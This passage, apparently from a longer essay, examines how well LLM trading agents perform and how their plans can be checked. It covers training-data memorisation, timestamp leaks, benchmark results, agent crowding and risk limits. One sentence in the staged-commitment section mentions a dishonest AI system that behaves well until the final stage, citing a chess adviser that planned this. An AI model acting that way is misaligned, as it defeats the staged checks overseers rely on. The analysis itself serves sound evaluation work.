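Language models create another problem for backtests, because they may have memorised market outcomes during training. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites experiments in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to within 1 per cent for dates covered by its training, but made far larger errors for later dates. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the impressive backtested returns of most trading systems based on language models disappear when the test moves past the period covered by the model's training data.

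Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, measured this for 598 earnings announcements. A GPT-based model, given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, predicted whether the stock would do better or worse than the market. It was right for 59.2 per cent of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3 per cent of those after it. A Gemini-based agent that was given the company's name earned 0.33 per cent per announcement before the cutoff and lost 0.26 per cent after it.

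Leaks can also come from the data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives the example of a headline published at 16:05, five minutes after the stock market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they let the agent trade at 16:00 on news from 16:05. In such a test, a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news seemed to earn 0.32 per cent per trade. With the correct times and trades at the next morning's prices, it lost 0.07 per cent.

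Wang also built an automatic check for such leaks. It replays an agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which random prices and headlines replace everything after a chosen day. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, later data had leaked into its input. The first version missed 12 of 16 leaks that Wang had planted in runs on 2026 data, because the chosen day was never one when the agent made decisions. The corrected version caught all 48 planted leaks across three periods.

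The check can't detect information a model retained from training. Using only data from after the official training cutoff helps, but *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that models sometimes contain information about events after that date. A live test avoids both kinds of leak.

### How AI traders have done

In the study that introduced the leak check, Wang had six models trade 56 large US stocks on 2026 prices. Three had training cutoffs before the test period. The other three had cutoffs between January and June 2026, so their training may have covered some of those prices. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on four months of prices chosen to fall after their training. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents on live prices with imaginary money. The start-up Nof1 gave each model $10,000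 in its Alpha Arena contests. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the results of the first season, in which models traded cryptocurrencies, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers the results of later contests in technology stocks.

| Test | Length | Result | Simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2026 prices | 217 trading days | model averages from −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% (index fund) |
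| *StockBench* | four months | most models above the benchmark, several above 2% | 0.4% (buy and hold) |
| Fayaz and colleagues | 7 trading days | 0.62% overall; 35 of 200 agents beat the benchmark | 1.86% (index fund) |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 16 days | final balances from $4,126 to $12,231; two of six models gained | not reported |
| Alpha Arena, stocks | four contests of two weeks | about a third of the money lost; 6 of 32 results in profit | not reported |

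A return alone is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that holds stocks in a rising market can gain without choosing them well. Wang therefore split each return into the part explained by the agent's exposure to the market and to common investment styles, and a remainder called alpha. None of 91 runs in 2020, 2022 and 2026 had an alpha clearly different from zero. The agents' trades also did about as well as the same trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same industry. A mechanical rule that followed price trends earned 19.0 per cent in 2026, more than twice the best model's average.

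However, the alpha of a single run has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent that truly beat the market by 3 points a year would need about 23 years of results to show it. The average alpha over all the runs is a more precise estimate. It is −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1. These agents are therefore unlikely to have had even a small advantage on average, though one of them might have.

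Random variation between runs also makes the models hard to rank. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points. *StockBench* concludes that language models can trade profitably, but luck could easily explain the margin by which its several returns above 2 per cent beat the benchmark. A later survey, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), cites *StockBench* as evidence that most language-model trading agents fail to beat buy and hold, which contradicts the original paper.

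*When Agents Trade* (2025) also reports profits in live markets. But one of its trading systems lost 38.7 per cent on Tesla stock with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test in stocks and prediction markets, success in one market didn't carry over to the other.

Managing a betting account for a whole season resembles running a small business. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that the start-up General Reasoning gave eight AI systems detailed statistics and had them bet through a simulated 2023–24 Premier League season. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money, even though the results may have been in their training data.

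### Many agents in one market

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test with real money, a 21-day contest on their own company's platform. Users funded 3,505 accounts, and copies of one model traded the same 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly to speculate. In one case, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Only 16.2 per cent of all accounts finished in profit. The rules were unusually harsh, with a 2.3 per cent fee on every trade and the periodic elimination of the weakest coin, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary markets.

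The company later launched a separate platform where a second group of agents, most of them using imaginary money, traded contracts at the live prices of a public exchange. Over one week, 15 per cent of these agents made money, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of ordinary traders with accounts of similar size.

To investigate how much of such crowding comes from communication, Fayaz and colleagues divided their agents into groups, some of which could share messages or notes. In two of the four model families, agents that could communicate held far more of the same stocks than isolated ones. But all 50 agents based on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought the semiconductor stock TSM, including ten that couldn't communicate. Five of those ten bought it in the same second at the same price.

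Imaginary orders don't move prices, so this crowding didn't make buying more expensive for the agents. With enough real money, they would have driven up the price they paid. Investors who ask copies of the same AI system for advice can therefore spoil a plan they have never read.

### Checking part of a plan

A verifier who can't confirm that a plan will make money may still be able to limit the plan's losses. Suppose a fund must keep half its money in cash and may not borrow. If its stocks became worthless, it would still have the cash. A program can enforce the cash rule by rejecting any order that would put more than half the fund in stocks, without judging whether the order is wise.

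In a small study with one GPT-based model, Wang told the agent to keep half its money in cash. This limit reduced the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 18.4 percentage points. It raised the return by 24.3 points in the falling market of 2022 but lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when prices recovered after a crash. Someone checking a cash limit can confirm how much of the money is at risk, but not whether the risk is worth taking.

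A stop-loss order, which is triggered once a stock has fallen by a set amount, gives a weaker guarantee than the right to sell at a fixed price, because it guarantees only an attempt to sell. Suppose a fund buys a share for $100 and sets the order to trigger after an 8 per cent fall. If the share closes at $95 and opens the next morning at $70 after bad news, the fund loses 30 per cent.

Limits also work better in the program that sends the orders than in the AI's instructions. Many of the agents that Barton and colleagues studied traded with borrowed money and faced a forced sale if their losses grew too large. In 45 per cent of the decisions to open a position, the agent stated how far the price could move before a forced sale, but still took a position of the usual size. These positions ended in a forced sale 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others.

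Investors can also try a plan with a small sum to see whether the orders go through, what the fees are and whether the agent follows its rules. They learn little from this about how the market would react to the full plan. In the earlier example of a share that falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares sold, a trial sale of 100 shares lowers the price by only 10 cents. A short trial also cannot show that the plan has an advantage if showing this takes 23 years of results.

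Committing the money in stages limits the loss from an early failure. A fund that releases $1 million a quarter can lose at most $3 million of its original money in the first three quarters. But a plan with a 1 per cent chance each quarter of losing everything would survive a ten-quarter trial 90 per cent of the time, and would then have a 26 per cent chance of ruin over the next thirty quarters. A dishonest system could also behave well until the last stage, as one of the chess advisers had planned to do. Some plans can't be split into stages at all. A factory that is only one-tenth built, for example, produces nothing.

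A single claim in a plan, such as today's price of a bond or whether the borrower may repay it early, is often easy to check. Checking it confirms only that claim, but one false claim can be enough to reject the plan. In the memecoin contest, for example, the fee is 2.3 per cent per trade, so a coin has to rise by about 4.8 per cent just to cover the cost of buying and selling it. If prices don't change, an account that buys and sells with all its money 20 times loses 61 per cent to fees. Anyone could have worked this out from the rules before the contest began, without predicting any coin's price. A plan whose separate claims are all true still depends on a forecast, which can't be checked against future prices until they are known.

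### Bad plans and uncheckable plans

Losses by AI traders don't show that financial plans are hard to check. Many of these plans were bad, and a verifier could have rejected some of them from the fees alone. Other plans may have made a profit without evidence that should have convinced a careful investor. The trading tests measure what the plans earned, not whether a verifier could have judged them correctly in advance.

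The published record is also a biased sample. Researchers seldom report the rules that failed, which makes strategies look better than they are. But anyone with a strategy that works has good reason to keep it secret, because returns fall so much after publication. Wang tested general-purpose models that saw only public prices and headlines, and notes that an agent with private data or its own proven signal would be a different system.

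To measure how well people can check financial plans, researchers would have to collect verdicts on many plans before anyone knew the results, then compare the verdicts with the results. The experiments with weak judges made this comparison for computer programs and puzzles, where the right answer was available at once. For a pension plan, researchers would have to wait thirty years, and would then learn how it did in only one of the ways events could have gone.
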